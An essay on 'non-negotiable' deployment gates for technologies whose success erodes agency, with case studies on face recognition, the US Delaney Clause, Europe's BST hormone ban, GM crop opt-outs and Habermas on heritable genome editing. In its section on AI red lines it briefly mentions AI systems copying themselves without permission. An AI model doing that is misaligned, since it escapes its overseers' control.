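# Non-negotiable deployment gates for technologies whose success would erode human agency

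## What a non-negotiable gate is

A gate is a test that a technology must pass before anyone may release or use it. Most gates test for defects, and a maker who fixes the defects passes. Some people want a different kind of gate for technologies they oppose because of what would happen if the technology worked perfectly. They also want this gate to be non-negotiable, or a veto, meaning that a technology that fails is refused however large its benefits.

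Face recognition can raise both worries. The software compares a photograph of an unknown person with stored photographs of known people and returns likely matches. When a match is wrong, the police may arrest the wrong person. Nijeer Parks of Paterson, New Jersey, spent ten days in jail for a shoplifting that happened while he was 30 miles away, according to the ACLU of New Jersey. Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent nearly six months in custody after a match tied her to bank fraud in North Dakota. Unrelated probation violations also contributed to part of that time, according to Gulf News' *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*.

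A system that produces such arrests is faulty, but the fault can be remedied. Requiring corroboration, for example, protects people whom the software misidentifies. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed against a detective who had allegedly relied only on a face match. The judge held that the Constitution forbids an arrest based solely on an uncorroborated conclusion by AI, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

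It does much less for people whom the software identifies correctly. The ACLU of New Jersey argues that even a perfectly accurate system would be unfit for police use in a free society, because people who fear losing their anonymity may stay away from a protest, a health clinic or a house of worship. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor quoted by the Algorithmic Justice League, says the technology is harmful when inaccurate and "incredibly oppressive the more accurate it gets." Whether the accurate system is more dangerous depends on how large each harm is, and comparing the harms requires defining some terms.

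### Agency, quality and two sources of harm

Human agency is people's capacity to form their own judgements, to act on them, and to contest or reverse decisions that affect them. An irresistible persuader would damage people's ability to form their own judgements. A camera network that recognised everyone would make some people afraid to act on their judgements, without changing the judgements themselves. An office that allowed no appeal against its software's decisions would take away people's power to contest them.

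Other definitions partly overlap with this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes risks to autonomy as effects on people's ability to make informed choices and act on them, which leaves out contesting and reversing decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) focuses on the practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. It adds that agency does not require people to supervise every action or understand every component. That limit is sensible, because most modern infrastructure would otherwise fail the test. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a looser definition that includes people "feeling disempowered". Feelings are a poor test for a gate because how people feel about a system doesn't reliably show whether they could overrule it.

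Quality is how well a technology does what it is meant to do, including its accuracy, reliability and safety in use. Calling a technology high quality does not imply approval of its purpose. By this definition, a system that correctly picks dissidents out of a crowd for a secret police force is high quality. Harm from failure occurs when a technology malfunctions or errs, and it shrinks as quality rises. Harm from success occurs when a technology works as intended, and it can grow as quality rises.

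Public debate about a technology tends to focus on its failures. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a critique of face recognition, observes that debates over "ethical AI" treat the harms as poor execution (thin datasets, badly set thresholds) and so assume that recognising people is a legitimate task. The paper objects to turning faces into identities that institutions can govern, and equal performance across all groups would not answer that objection.

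### Harm and the error rate

A simple formula shows when better quality makes matters worse. Let *e* be the error rate, *F* the harm per failure and *S* the harm per success. The expected harm per use is then

H = eF + (1 − e)S

Suppose a use causes 40 units of harm when the system errs (F) and 100 when it works (S). With an error rate of 0.20, the average harm per use is H = 0.20 × 40 + 0.80 × 100 = 88. If engineers cut the error rate to 0.01, H rises to 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 100 = 99.4. The system now errs one-twentieth as often but does more harm per use. These numbers are invented and show only the direction of the effect.

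Rearranging the formula gives H = S − e(S − F), so cutting errors raises harm whenever S is larger than F. If the two values are swapped, so that a failure causes harm of 100 and a success causes harm of 40, the same improvement lowers H from 52 to 40.6. For most products, S is close to zero. A pacemaker that keeps good time leaves nobody worse off, for example, so better engineering is enough to prevent the harm.

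The formula leaves out three things that matter in practice. The first is the number of uses. *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* points out that institutions gain grounds for deploying a system more widely when they can claim it is "more accurate". In the swapped example, each use does less harm after the improvement, but doubling the number of uses would still raise total harm from 52 to 81.2 for every original use. Total harm can therefore grow as quality improves, even when a failure does more harm than a success.

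The formula also averages over people, though neither errors nor the harms of success need fall on them evenly. According to the ACLU of New Jersey, a government test found one commercial algorithm 40 times more error-prone for Black women than for white men. The technical paper *Investigating the Impact of Inclusion in Face Recognition Training Data* (2020) warns in its ethics statement that better performance in any context can make a system more useful for oppression. It says African Americans and Hispanics in the United States would probably carry more of that burden, because police mugshot databases hold a disproportionate number of them.

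Finally, H measures harm per use, but some harm may need no use at all. An Australian essay in The Conversation argues that a government able to track everyone makes its citizens less free even if it never exploits that power. On that view, freedom requires that others be unable to interfere, not just unlikely to, so even a perfect system does harm as soon as it is switched on.

### Harm that grows and harm that nothing outweighs

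People in these debates often conflate the claim that the harm grows as the technology improves with the claim that no benefit can outweigh that harm. The two claims are independent, and only the second supports a veto.

Weighing means deciding by setting benefits against harms, so that enough benefit can justify any harm. If each success in the example also brings a benefit of 150, then at the error rate of 0.20 the expected benefit is 120 and the expected harm 88, a net gain of 32. At 0.01 the benefit is 148.5 and the harm 99.4, a net gain of 49.1. Someone who weighs can therefore agree that the improved system does more harm and still approve of it more readily than before. If the benefit per success were only 90, the same person would refuse both versions, but only until somebody found a large enough benefit (above about 100.4 for the improved system), whereas no benefit is large enough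 to lift a veto.

ITIF (2020), a technology-policy think tank, argued against a ban on police face recognition by weighing the technology's benefits against its harms. It called the benefits, such as solving crimes and finding witnesses, well proven and the harms mostly hypothetical, and concluded that a ban "would do more harm than good". A reader who thinks ITIF underrates the harms of surveillance can give them more weight and still use the same method.

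The essay in The Conversation holds that face surveillance is bad even when it works, and that it violates a right to control one's own biometric data. It grants that a good enough cause may override a right, but argues that hypothetical benefits are unlikely to qualify. Even when a technology's success violates a right, that harm alone does not justify a veto.

A veto can also be based on a technology's failure rather than its success. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) says that nobody should develop or deploy, "under any circumstances", a system whose malfunction could cause widespread loss of life or irreversible harm. This ban is absolute, but it would no longer apply if the maker could eliminate the possibility of such a malfunction. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), which deals with AI that cannot do what its makers claim, discusses refusing such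 systems instead of reforming them. It cites a critique that calls the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures "presumptively illegitimate". A presumption is weaker than a veto because a good enough case can rebut it.

A demand for a ban is poor evidence of whether somebody treats a gate as non-negotiable or weighs harms against benefits. Hartzog, in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity*, calls a ban "the only appropriate response". He argues in part that benign uses make the technology normal and existing law speeds the slide towards mass surveillance, so only prohibition can stop it. Someone who weighs the two could accept that argument, since it is a prediction about how weaker rules would fare. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) allows for bans where an application would cause an unacceptable "level or type of harm". A level of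 harm can be weighed against benefits, while a type of harm might be unacceptable in any amount. Yet the paper weighs risks against benefits when it suggests keeping AI out of nuclear command, citing the risk of an accidental launch "without proportional benefits".

So a veto needs a further argument. The argument might be moral, that damage to agency can't be weighed against benefits like convenience or lower crime, however large they are. Or it might be practical. If officials or executives regularly overrate benefits under financial pressure or out of fear, a fixed rule could give better results over many decisions than case-by-case judgement. Someone who believes in weighing harms against benefits could adopt a veto for that practical reason, but would have to give it up if the decision-makers' judgement improved.

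### What a gate can block, and who can hold it

A gate can be placed at research, development, sale or a particular use. An earlier gate stops more, including work that might have led to something harmless or to a defence. A gate on use leaves the technology in existence and has to cover every user. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes a veto against the military use of AI research that would apply late, at transfer and deployment, and leave inquiry and publication free. Meeting a threshold set in advance, such as a credible prospect of military integration, would trigger the veto, and those affected could appeal. Appeals over whether the facts met the threshold are compatible with a veto, but appeals arguing that the benefits justify an exception would make the decision a matter of weighing benefits against harms again.

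A gate can be narrow and still be non-negotiable. A legislature could forbid the police to match every face on the street in real time, and allow no exceptions, whatever the benefits, while leaving people free to unlock their phones with their faces. But a gate's scope determines which uses it prevents. The police who arrested Parks had asked colleagues in New York to run the search, and the neighbouring force in West Fargo operated the system that led Fargo's police to Lipps. A gate that only stopped a police force from running the software itself would have left both searches possible.

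Who holds a gate matters as much as where it is placed. A legislative body can hold one, as Teaneck, New Jersey, did when it barred its police from using face recognition in 2021. An official can too, and the state's attorney general banned the use of Clearview AI, a face-search tool, in January 2020. Companies can also refuse to supply a technology, and by 2020 some developers of face recognition had paused their work with police (The Appeal, 2020). But a company can lift its own pause whenever it likes, and Sahoo and colleagues argue that it will be under pressure to do so because institutions that hold back lose business to less scrupulous competitors. Their model for a treaty body is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Inspectors can find a breach, but stopping one generally requires states to act.

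Sahoo and colleagues also model why scattered responsibility fails. If *n* actors share responsibility in a chain and each link coordinates with probability α, the enforceable fraction of responsibility is αⁿ⁻¹/n. With their default values of six actors and α = 0.95, it is about 0.13. A binding veto raises the fraction to 1 only because they set it to that value, so the model illustrates the case for a single holder with real authority but does not test it.

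### Neighbouring rules

In AI policy, the common term is "red line", meaning a use or behaviour declared unacceptable in advance. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* separates prohibited human uses of AI from prohibited behaviours by AI systems, such as copying themselves without permission. It predicts that limits on use will typically be enforced through penalties after a violation. A red line enforced only by such penalties is not a gate, because the technology does not have to pass a test before it is deployed.

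The precautionary principle is a family of rules that allow or require protective action before scientists have proven a serious harm. It deals with uncertainty about harm, whereas a veto can apply to a harm that everybody expects.

A stop-rule halts an activity once a measured quantity crosses a threshold stated in advance. For example, a stop-rule might end a medical trial when deaths among the treated patients pass a set number.

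A moratorium is a halt that ends after a set time or when stated conditions hold. It can give people time to weigh the tradeoffs, so a person may support one without believing in a veto.

### Seven cases

People have proposed, enacted, weakened or defended gates of this kind in at least seven fields. In food law, the US ban on carcinogenic additives works as a veto, though it protects health rather than agency, and Europeans have disputed whether to add a "fourth hurdle" to safety, quality and efficacy. Some people object to heritable genome editing, which alters DNA that later generations inherit, for reasons that would remain even if the procedure were safe. Campaigners want to keep face recognition from the police even if it is accurate. Lawmakers have acted against manipulation, with measures ranging from rules on subliminal advertising to the EU's AI Act, and some AI companies have included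 limits on persuasive ability in their release rules. Critics of autonomous weapons object even to machines that would outperform soldiers, and Anthropic, an AI company, has refused to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance.

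## Food law: the US ban on carcinogenic additives and Europe's "fourth hurdle"

Food law has two precedents for vetoing a technology because of the harm its success would cause, but each has only half of what such a veto would need. The Delaney Clause, a US rule against additives that cause cancer, makes no allowance for benefits, but it deals with a physical harm that a safer additive would avoid. In Europe, opponents of bovine somatotropin (BST), a hormone that raises a cow's milk yield, objected to what would happen to small farms if the hormone worked. They eventually won a permanent ban, but on other grounds. Neither case concerns human agency, but both show how companies, regulators and courts handle such rules over several decades.

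### An absolute rule on cancer

Since 1958, anyone who wants to put a new additive in American food has had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe. For most kinds of harm, the FDA has discretion. It can find the largest dose that leaves animals unharmed, divide it by a safety factor (often 100) and permit the additive up to that level. Representative James Delaney of New York secured a proviso that removes this discretion for cancer. The FDA may not treat an additive as safe if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal", or found to do so in other appropriate tests. Congress applied a similar rule to colourings in 1960.

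The Delaney Clause makes no exception for benefits or for small doses. Dose matters because toxicologists feed test animals far more of an additive than any person would eat. If an additive gave cancer to one animal in 10,000, a test on 50 rats would have about a 0.5% chance of producing even one tumour, so they raise the dose to make an effect easier to detect. For other poisons, regulators use the test dose to calculate a safe one, but the clause bans an additive at any dose once a test shows that it causes cancer. Its defenders argued that nobody knew how to set a safe dose for a carcinogen, which was a fair description of the science in 1958.

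The rule is absolute but narrow. The legal definition of an additive excludes ingredients that experts generally recognise as safe, as well as uses that the government approved before 1958. The clause also does not cover carcinogens that occur naturally in food.

In March 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin after a Canadian study found bladder tumours in rats whose diet was 5% saccharin. A person would have had to drink hundreds of cans of diet soda a day to match the dose. The FDA had already forced cyclamate, saccharin's main rival, off the market, so a ban would have left diabetics and dieters without any low-calorie sweetener. The Delaney clause did not let the FDA take any of this into account, but it influenced Congress, which that November blocked the ban for 18 months and required a cancer warning on the label instead. Congress extended the moratorium repeatedly. Researchers eventually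 traced the tumours to a process in the rats' urine that does not occur in people, and Congress dropped the warning in 2000.

A veto in a statute binds the agency that applies it, but the legislature that wrote it can suspend it. Congress suspended the veto for saccharin because the public wanted the product, so benefits still decided the case, though it was Congress rather than the agency that weighed them. Nobody knew until much later that the rat result was misleading.

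In 1986 the FDA tried to create a general exception for trivial risks. It approved two dyes for cosmetics, Orange No. 17 and Red No. 19, even though both had caused cancer in animals. It put the lifetime risk to a user at no more than one in 19 billion for the orange dye and one in nine million for the red. If all of the roughly 240 million Americans had faced those risks, the red dye would have caused about 27 cancers and the orange dye almost certainly none. The FDA relied on a legal doctrine that lets officials ignore trifles, but a federal appeals court rejected the argument in *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987). The judges accepted that the risks were tiny, but held that Congress had written a rule without such an exception and had known how rigid it was.

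The court also pointed to remarks in the 1960 debate that colourings are inessential and that consumers could do without the carcinogenic ones. On that reading, Congress had weighed the benefits once, for the whole class of products, and judged them small. So the clause is only weak evidence that lawmakers thought no benefit could justify a cancer risk. They may have adopted an absolute rule because they expected consumers to lose little by it.

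The Delaney Clause applied to pesticide residues when processing concentrated them above the level allowed on the raw crop, so the law could permit a residue on fresh tomatoes and forbid it in tomato paste. The Environmental Protection Agency wanted to overlook negligible risks from four pesticides, but a federal appeals court stopped it in *Les v. Reilly* (1992), holding that only Congress could change the rule. The National Research Council had already pointed out in 1987 that the clause could keep out a new pesticide with a very small cancer risk while farmers went on using an older, more dangerous one. An absolute rule can increase total harm when refusing one product leaves a worse one in use.

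Congress took pesticide residues out of the clause in 1996, and the House passed the change by 417 votes to none. The new test is a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, but regulators may allow some riskier residues if losing the pesticide would expose consumers to a greater danger or seriously disrupt the food supply.

The clause still applies to other additives. In January 2025 the FDA used it to revoke approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines. The dye causes thyroid tumours in male rats through a hormonal mechanism that, according to the FDA, does not occur in humans. The agency said claims of a risk to people were "not supported by the available scientific information", but the law still required it to revoke the approval. Food manufacturers have until January 2027 to comply and drug manufacturers until January 2028.

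The FDA was thus enforcing a ban without believing that anyone was in danger. The loss is probably small, since other red colourings exist. The delay is more revealing, because it shows that officials who had no power to waive the veto could still leave it unused. The FDA barred the dye from cosmetics in 1990 but left it in food for another 35 years, and acted only after health and consumer groups petitioned it in 2022.

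### A hormone that worked too well

Every cow's pituitary gland makes bovine somatotropin (BST). In the 1980s Monsanto, Eli Lilly and other companies learned to manufacture it with genetically engineered bacteria, and farmers could expect injections to raise milk yields by 10% to 20%. European law classed the product as a veterinary medicine, so the maker had to show three things to get a licence: safety, quality (purity and consistent manufacture) and efficacy (that the product does what the maker claims).

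A product can meet all three criteria and still do harm because it works. The European Community already produced more milk than it could sell and capped output with quotas. Richard Livsey, a Liberal Democrat MP, described the consequences in a House of Commons debate in November 1989 (Hansard, 1989). Britain had about 3 million dairy cows, each giving 5,500 litres on average, and BST would push the yield above 6,000. With total output fixed by quota, the herd would have to shrink as the yield per cow grew. A 10% rise in yield would cut the number of cows needed by about 9%, and a 20% rise would cut it by about 17%. If every farmer used the hormone, between 270,000 and 500,000 cows would be surplus. Livsey expected small farms to bear most of the loss, and a more effective hormone would have made the loss larger.

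Supporters of a "fourth hurdle" wanted licensing to take account of social and economic effects like these. The European Commission, which drafts Community law, had not gone that far, but it proposed that no country license BST before 1991, to allow time to study the effects.

David Curry, the junior agriculture minister, defended the three existing criteria. He granted that the social questions were legitimate, but he did not want "politics masquerading as science" and thought politicians should answer them through farm policy rather than licensing. His main objection was that nobody had formulated a fourth criterion that could be applied objectively. Forecasts depended on guesses about how cost-effective BST would be and how many farmers would use it. Its effects would also be hard to separate from those of better breeding and feeding, since yields had risen by 27% between 1970 and 1988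 without it. He also argued that companies would stop investing in Europe if a product could pass every scientific test and still be refused a licence.

Ron Davies, speaking for Labour, replied that politics would decide the matter whatever the licensing rules were. He said that ministers from the other eleven member states had already opposed Britain that June. He argued that a company would be better off with a published fourth criterion than with a licence that an improvised political decision then made worthless. Davies also found a contradiction in the ministry's memorandum. In one paragraph, the ministry assured companies that the government would block a product only on firm scientific grounds, but in the next it told them that non-scientific issues belonged outside the licensing system. Companies would then have to pass two tests instead of one.

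Curry also answered that farmers and shoppers could choose for themselves, and that nobody would force BST on a farmer. John Home Robertson, a Labour MP, thought this naive, because once some farmers had used BST to cut their costs, competition would compel the others to use it too. Shoppers had even less choice, because tests could not readily distinguish manufactured BST from natural BST in milk. The Milk Marketing Board was already mixing unlabelled milk from the trial herds into the general supply, where it made up less than 0.01% of the total. John Greenway, a Conservative who supported the government, worried that people who could not avoid BST milk would stop buying milk.

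Davies correctly predicted that politics would settle the question, but the fourth criterion had no agreed content, as Curry said. Davies wanted it to cover socio-economic and environmental effects, his colleague Martyn Jones wanted it to cover ethical and environmental ones, and Home Robertson called it "the ethical, or socio-economic, criterion". When Curry pressed for a workable version, Davies asked whether the minister would adopt one if he produced it. The proposal was not clearly a veto either. Home Robertson wanted to balance a company's right to profit against the interests of consumers and the countryside, which would still mean weighing harms against benefits, but with more kinds of harm counted. The House approved the government's motion without a vote.

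### How the grounds for the ban changed

In April 1990 the Council of Ministers imposed a moratorium until the end of the year. Officially, the Community needed time to develop rules for such products. *From Beer to BST* (Rothberg, 1990) argued that the Commission's real concern was the survival of small farms and had little to do with safety. The Council kept extending the moratorium. According to BioWorld, a biotechnology trade publication, it based the extension through December 1993 on a Commission report about the effects on milk production and the danger of a fall in consumption. BioWorld also reported the industry's objection that this would be the first ban "based solely on socioeconomic reasoning".

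The industry's case grew stronger in January 1993, when the Community's committee on veterinary medicines found BST safe for humans and animals. The Council nevertheless voted in December 1994 to keep the ban until the end of 1999, when the milk quotas were also due to expire. *The Future of Bovine Somatotropin in the European Union* (Van Berkum, Bijman and colleagues, 1996) gives the two main reasons. The first was that BST would favour farms with large quotas and upset the beef market as farmers slaughtered surplus cows. The second was that consumers disliked BST so much that they might buy less milk and beef. Doubts about the health of treated cows also counted against it.

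Evidence from the United States soon weakened the part of the Council's case that predicted a consumer boycott. American farmers began using BST in February 1994, and about 11% of them had adopted it by that November. Van Berkum and colleagues concluded that consumers who express concern in advance do not necessarily change what they buy once the product arrives. European shoppers might have behaved differently.

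The companies sued over a narrower issue, the Commission's refusal to assess BST residues while the moratorium made sales impossible. A medicine for food animals needs an official decision on residues before it can be licensed. In Eli Lilly's case, the Court of First Instance (1998) annulled the refusal. It reasoned that the Commission could not use a moratorium the Council had imposed for socio-economic reasons to block a procedure that protects public health. Monsanto won on the same reasoning in April 1999.

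France appealed, and the European Court of Justice reversed the Monsanto ruling in *France v Monsanto Company and Commission* (2002). It held that residue decisions and marketing licences are linked, because residue limits are set only for substances that somebody intends to sell, so the Commission could take the moratorium into account. The court did not need to decide whether BST was dangerous, and it dismissed as inadmissible a plea in which France had invoked public health and the precautionary principle. Neither court held that a ban on social grounds was unlawful. The 1998 judgment left the moratorium in place and confirmed that it could still keep BST off the market.

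By the time of the 2002 ruling, the Council had replaced the moratorium with a permanent ban on different grounds. In March 1999 a scientific committee on animal welfare reported that BST increases the risk of mastitis, a painful udder infection, and of foot and leg disorders. It also found that the hormone can impair reproduction and cause severe reactions at the injection site. A 1998 directive already prohibited giving farm animals any substance, except to treat or prevent disease, unless studies or experience had shown that it does not harm their health or welfare. BST treats no disease and the committee had found that it harms cows, so it did not meet this standard. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 17 December 1999 concerning the placing on the market* (1999) relies on these findings and does not mention small farms, milk surpluses or consumers' dislike of the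 hormone. The ban took effect on 1 January 2000, and the EU's legal database still listed it as in force in August 2026.

In the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a Council decision* (1999), the agriculture committee acknowledged that animal welfare was decisive in law, but it still raised the older objections that BST would worsen surpluses, that consumers rejected it and that it "removes the foundations of non-industrial farming". The committee also told the Commission to "step up its efforts to find scientific evidence" that BST endangers people, which puts the conclusion before the evidence. It proposed a recital on possible risks to human health, but the Council left it out. The article *The regulation of rbST* traces how the grounds shifted from milk policy to consumer fears, then possible carcinogenicity and finally animal welfare.

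The animal welfare objection to BST was real. Livsey and Jones had both raised concerns about the health of treated cows in 1989, before any moratorium. Canada, which had no part in European farm politics, refused BST in January 1999 because of its effects on cattle, according to Mandala Projects. The social objections that animal welfare replaced were also real, but only animal welfare could be supported by a scientific report and an existing directive.

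Trade law gave the Council a further reason to prefer it. The United States had argued from the start that the BST ban broke an agreement against unnecessary technical obstacles to trade, part of the GATT system of treaties. Rothberg proposed a test for such disputes. A country would have to prove that its rule's benefits outweighed the harm to world trade, and only benefits to safety, quality or effectiveness would count. The test leaves out social harms, just as a veto leaves out a product's benefits, so the survival of small farms has no weight and the ban fails however many farms it saves.

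The threat of retaliation was credible. When the Community banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, shutting out about $100 million of American exports, Washington put an additional 100% tariff on European goods worth the same amount. Blythman's *The milking of the cash cow* reports that Gillian Shephard, a British agriculture minister, told consumer groups that a BST ban could be illegal under GATT. In 1998 the World Trade Organization (WTO), GATT's successor, ruled against the beef ban because the EU had not based it on a proper risk assessment. In spring 1999, Farmers Weekly's *Monsanto in milk hormone row* reported that the United States was expected to challenge any renewal of the BST ban too.

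The 1999 decision was well prepared for such a challenge because it was backed by a scientific report and did not restrict trade in dairy products. According to the Commission's explanatory memorandum, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1999)544* (1999), the proposal does not affect dairy imports. The Parliament's committee complained that WTO rules would allow an import ban only with conclusive evidence of a risk to human health. Europeans could still eat cheese from treated American cows, and companies could still make BST in Europe for export. The decision itself cites only animal welfare, so the influence of trade law on the choice of grounds is an inference from the timing.

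The welfare grounds given in 1999 shifted the basis of the ban from the harm the hormone would do by working to a defect in the hormone itself. A manufacturer could in principle overcome this objection with a hormone that raised yields without causing mastitis or lameness. That hormone would threaten small farms at least as much as the old one, but the 1999 reasons would no longer apply. Still, the welfare grounds have lasted better than the economic ones would have. The EU abolished milk quotas in 2015, which removed much of the original economic argument, but the ban stayed.

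Curry also got part of what he wanted. The European Commission's *Report on Public Health Aspects of the Use of Bovine Somatotrophin* (1999), written by a scientific committee, assigns risk assessment to scientists and risk management to politicians. Risk management includes ethical and economic considerations and any comparison of risks with benefits. Europe had not adopted a fourth hurdle for veterinary medicines, but its politicians had kept the power to refuse a product after the scientists had finished their assessment.

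### Laws that admit social criteria

Curry had complained that nobody could formulate a fourth test, but Norway produced one less than four years later. Its Gene Technology Act of 1993 requires the use of genetically modified (GM) organisms to be ethically justifiable and socially acceptable as well as safe. Officials deciding whether to allow a release must give considerable weight to its benefit to society and its contribution to sustainable development. Under regulations from 2005, they assess this by asking whether people need the product, whether it helps to solve a social problem, whether it is significantly better than what is already on the market, and whether it creates problems for existing production that ought to continue.

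BST would have been hard to justify under those questions, because Europe already had too much milk. The Norwegian test doesn't automatically bar a product that causes social harm, because a large enough benefit counts in the applicant's favour. In practice, though, it has been strict. Norway has rejected several GM crops that the EU had approved, and purple carnations are among the few GM products it has allowed. Its advisory board on biotechnology has objected, for instance, to maize that tolerates glufosinate, a weedkiller that Norway bans, because importing the maize would support the use of the chemical elsewhere. A government-appointed committee reviewed the Act in 2023 and split over how far to relax it for gene-edited organisms. The government had not replaced the Act by 2025.

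EU countries had less freedom. France tried to stop farmers growing Monsanto's GM maize MON 810, but the European Court of Justice held that a national ban needed a full scientific evaluation showing a "serious" risk, as Courthouse News reported. A government that objected to the maize for social reasons had to find a safety reason, much as the Council had done with BST.

Directive 2015/412 removed that difficulty for GM crop cultivation. A member state can first ask the company, without giving a reason, to exclude the state's territory from the EU authorisation. If the company refuses, the state can ban cultivation on grounds that include socio-economic impact, farm policy and land use. The ban must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and it may not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. A government can therefore accept that a crop is safe and still refuse to let it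 be grown. This is the closest food law comes to a gate on harm from a technology's success, although the proportionality requirement still involves some weighing of the ban's benefits against its burdens.

By October 2015, seventeen member states and four regions in two others had already used the directive to ask for exclusion, mostly from all GM cultivation. The companies did not object, and in 2016 the Commission removed those territories from the authorisation of MON 810. The governments therefore never had to defend an exclusion on social grounds, and courts have had little occasion to decide how much evidence such grounds require. Like the BST ban, the directive does not restrict imports, so a country that forbids its farmers to grow a GM maize must still let traders import the approved grain.

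The opt-out may also come to cover fewer new crops. In December 2025, negotiators for the Council and the Parliament provisionally agreed to treat many gene-edited plants like conventionally bred ones. Member states would have no right to ban growing those plants.

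## Heritable genome editing and objections that would survive a safe procedure

The gene-editing tools that EU negotiators agreed to treat leniently in plants also work on human embryos. Most of the rules against using them to make babies rest on doubts about safety or a lack of public agreement, so they would lose their basis if the procedure became safe and the public accepted it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised an objection that would still apply to a safe procedure, but he aimed it at parents who choose talents for their children and made an exception for preventing grave disease. Europe's treaty on biomedicine forbids heritable editing for either purpose.

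Gene editing changes DNA at a chosen place in a cell. Doctors already use it on living patients, including a baby treated in 2025 for a rare and dangerous metabolic disorder. Hunt (2026) points out in *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* that such patients can still pass the disease-causing mutation on to their children. Heritable editing changes an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, so the edit can reach every cell of the future body, including the reproductive cells. Later generations can inherit both the correction and any mistake. Consent does not cleanly separate the two practices, because neither an embryo nor a sick baby can agree to treatment.

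### Habermas's argument

In *The Future of Human Nature*, Habermas (2003) opposed "liberal eugenics", in which parents rather than the state choose their children's genes. He starts from an assumption people make whenever they hold each other responsible, that each adult leads her own life and none is permanently subordinate to another. To live by that assumption, a person must be able to separate what she is from what others have made of her. Habermas thinks she can do so because her life began with something nobody controlled, the chance combination of her parents' genes.

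Parents also shape their children after birth, but largely by talking to them, and they have reasons for what they ask. A girl whose parents push her towards the piano can argue or quit. As an adult, she can work out why they wanted a pianist and free herself from their wish. If they had edited her genes to make her musical, she would have no such exchange to revisit. Habermas calls the genetic programme "a mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact".

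Parents might edit a daughter's genome to suit an ambition they have for her. Jürgen Habermas sees no harm if she comes to share that ambition. But if she rejects it, she may feel that someone else is a co-author of her life, and then find it harder to take full responsibility for how she lives.

He also fears that designing children would undermine equality between the generations. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, and although they always owe their parents their existence, chance determines which qualities they inherit. A designed person would owe some of her qualities to a decision that she could neither undo nor make in turn about the person who designed her.

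Habermas makes an exception for medicine because a doctor who prevents extreme suffering can reasonably presume that the future person would agree. The doctor therefore treats the embryo as someone who will one day have a say. Parents who pick a talent for their child rely only on their own preferences.

Better technique does not answer this objection. Even if a laboratory made exactly the change the parents ordered and no other, their daughter could still object to that change. In Habermas's view, hiding the edit from her would not help either, since her parents would then have deceived her as well as designed her.

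Habermas accepts that his argument would lapse if the grown child could painlessly reverse the edit. He objects to someone else making an irrevocable choice for the child, and he denies relying on any natural or sacred order. His argument therefore does not require human nature to be fixed. A common reply, which the philosopher Elizabeth Fenton makes and Blackford endorses, is that human nature was never fixed, but this does not answer Habermas's objection.

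Habermas's argument is more tentative than its conclusion. He says only that an edited person may come to feel this way, and he asks why people should not just get used to it. He also admits that appeals to how humanity understands itself lack the force of strict moral reasons. Nobody can yet check how edited people will feel, because the first children known to have been born from edited embryos are still at primary school, and a ban prevents the births that would supply better evidence.

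### Replies from defenders of enhancement

Some philosophers think parents should do what Habermas wants to forbid. In *Getting better all the time*, Harris argues that we have a moral duty to use genetic technology to make people healthier, more intelligent and longer-lived. Julian Savulescu holds that couples should select the child likely to have the best life from those they could have. *A not so new eugenics*, a critique of both men, singles them out for how fervently they make this case.

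The most familiar argument for genetic enhancement is that upbringing also shapes people without their consent. According to a critical review by Rubin (2008), Harris claims that enhancement has the same goal as education, so if one is good, so is the other. Sorgner (2015) argues in *The Future of Education* that the two are similar in structure and that people who approve of educational enhancement should be inclined to approve of genetic enhancement.

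Habermas replies that a child can contest her upbringing. But he also considers parents who drill a small child into a tennis champion before she is old enough to refuse. If the effects really are irreversible, he says, the drilling deserves the same criticism as the edit. This keeps his position consistent, but his objection is now to any parental choice that fixes the course of a child's life and that she cannot revise, whether through genes or training.

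Habermas needs some reason to think that genome edits constrain people more than their upbringing does. A *Metapsychology* review of his book *The Future of Human Nature* objects that the genome is one developmental resource among many, not a program. According to *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas*, he must either make speculative empirical claims about how genes affect a person's sense of herself or stop relying on the contrast between editing and education.

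Habermas's defence is that the child is harmed by knowing she was designed, however much or little her genes determine. If so, an edit that had no effect would trouble her as much as a successful one. Total harm could still grow as the procedure improved, because more parents would use it. Elsewhere, he says the objection holds only if the chosen trait narrows the range of lives open to the child. On that version, an edit is worse the more effectively it produces such a trait.

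Defenders of enhancement also argue that an edit does not replace an earlier self, since an embryo has no character or plans to override, and that nobody chooses her own genes anyway. The philosophers Thomas Nagel and Thomas McCarthy pressed Habermas on why it should matter to a person whether chance or a designer settled her genes. He answers that she can ask a designer for reasons. Once editing is available, even an unedited child can ask her parents why they left her as she was, and parents who decline a permitted edit may face accusations of neglect. Editing would therefore affect families that never use it, so letting each family decide for itself would not fully meet the objection.

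The reply works better for choices that settle who will exist. Savulescu's principle was first about selecting embryos, and a person born from a selected embryo can't complain that her parents should have picked a different one, since she would then not have been born. Habermas grants something similar for edits so extensive that they would create a different person, although he thinks others could still object on her behalf. But a person who had a small edit as an embryo can say that she would rather not have had it. Pugh (2014) concludes in *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom* that many liberal objections misread Habermas, but he too thinks that supporters of enhancement have answers.

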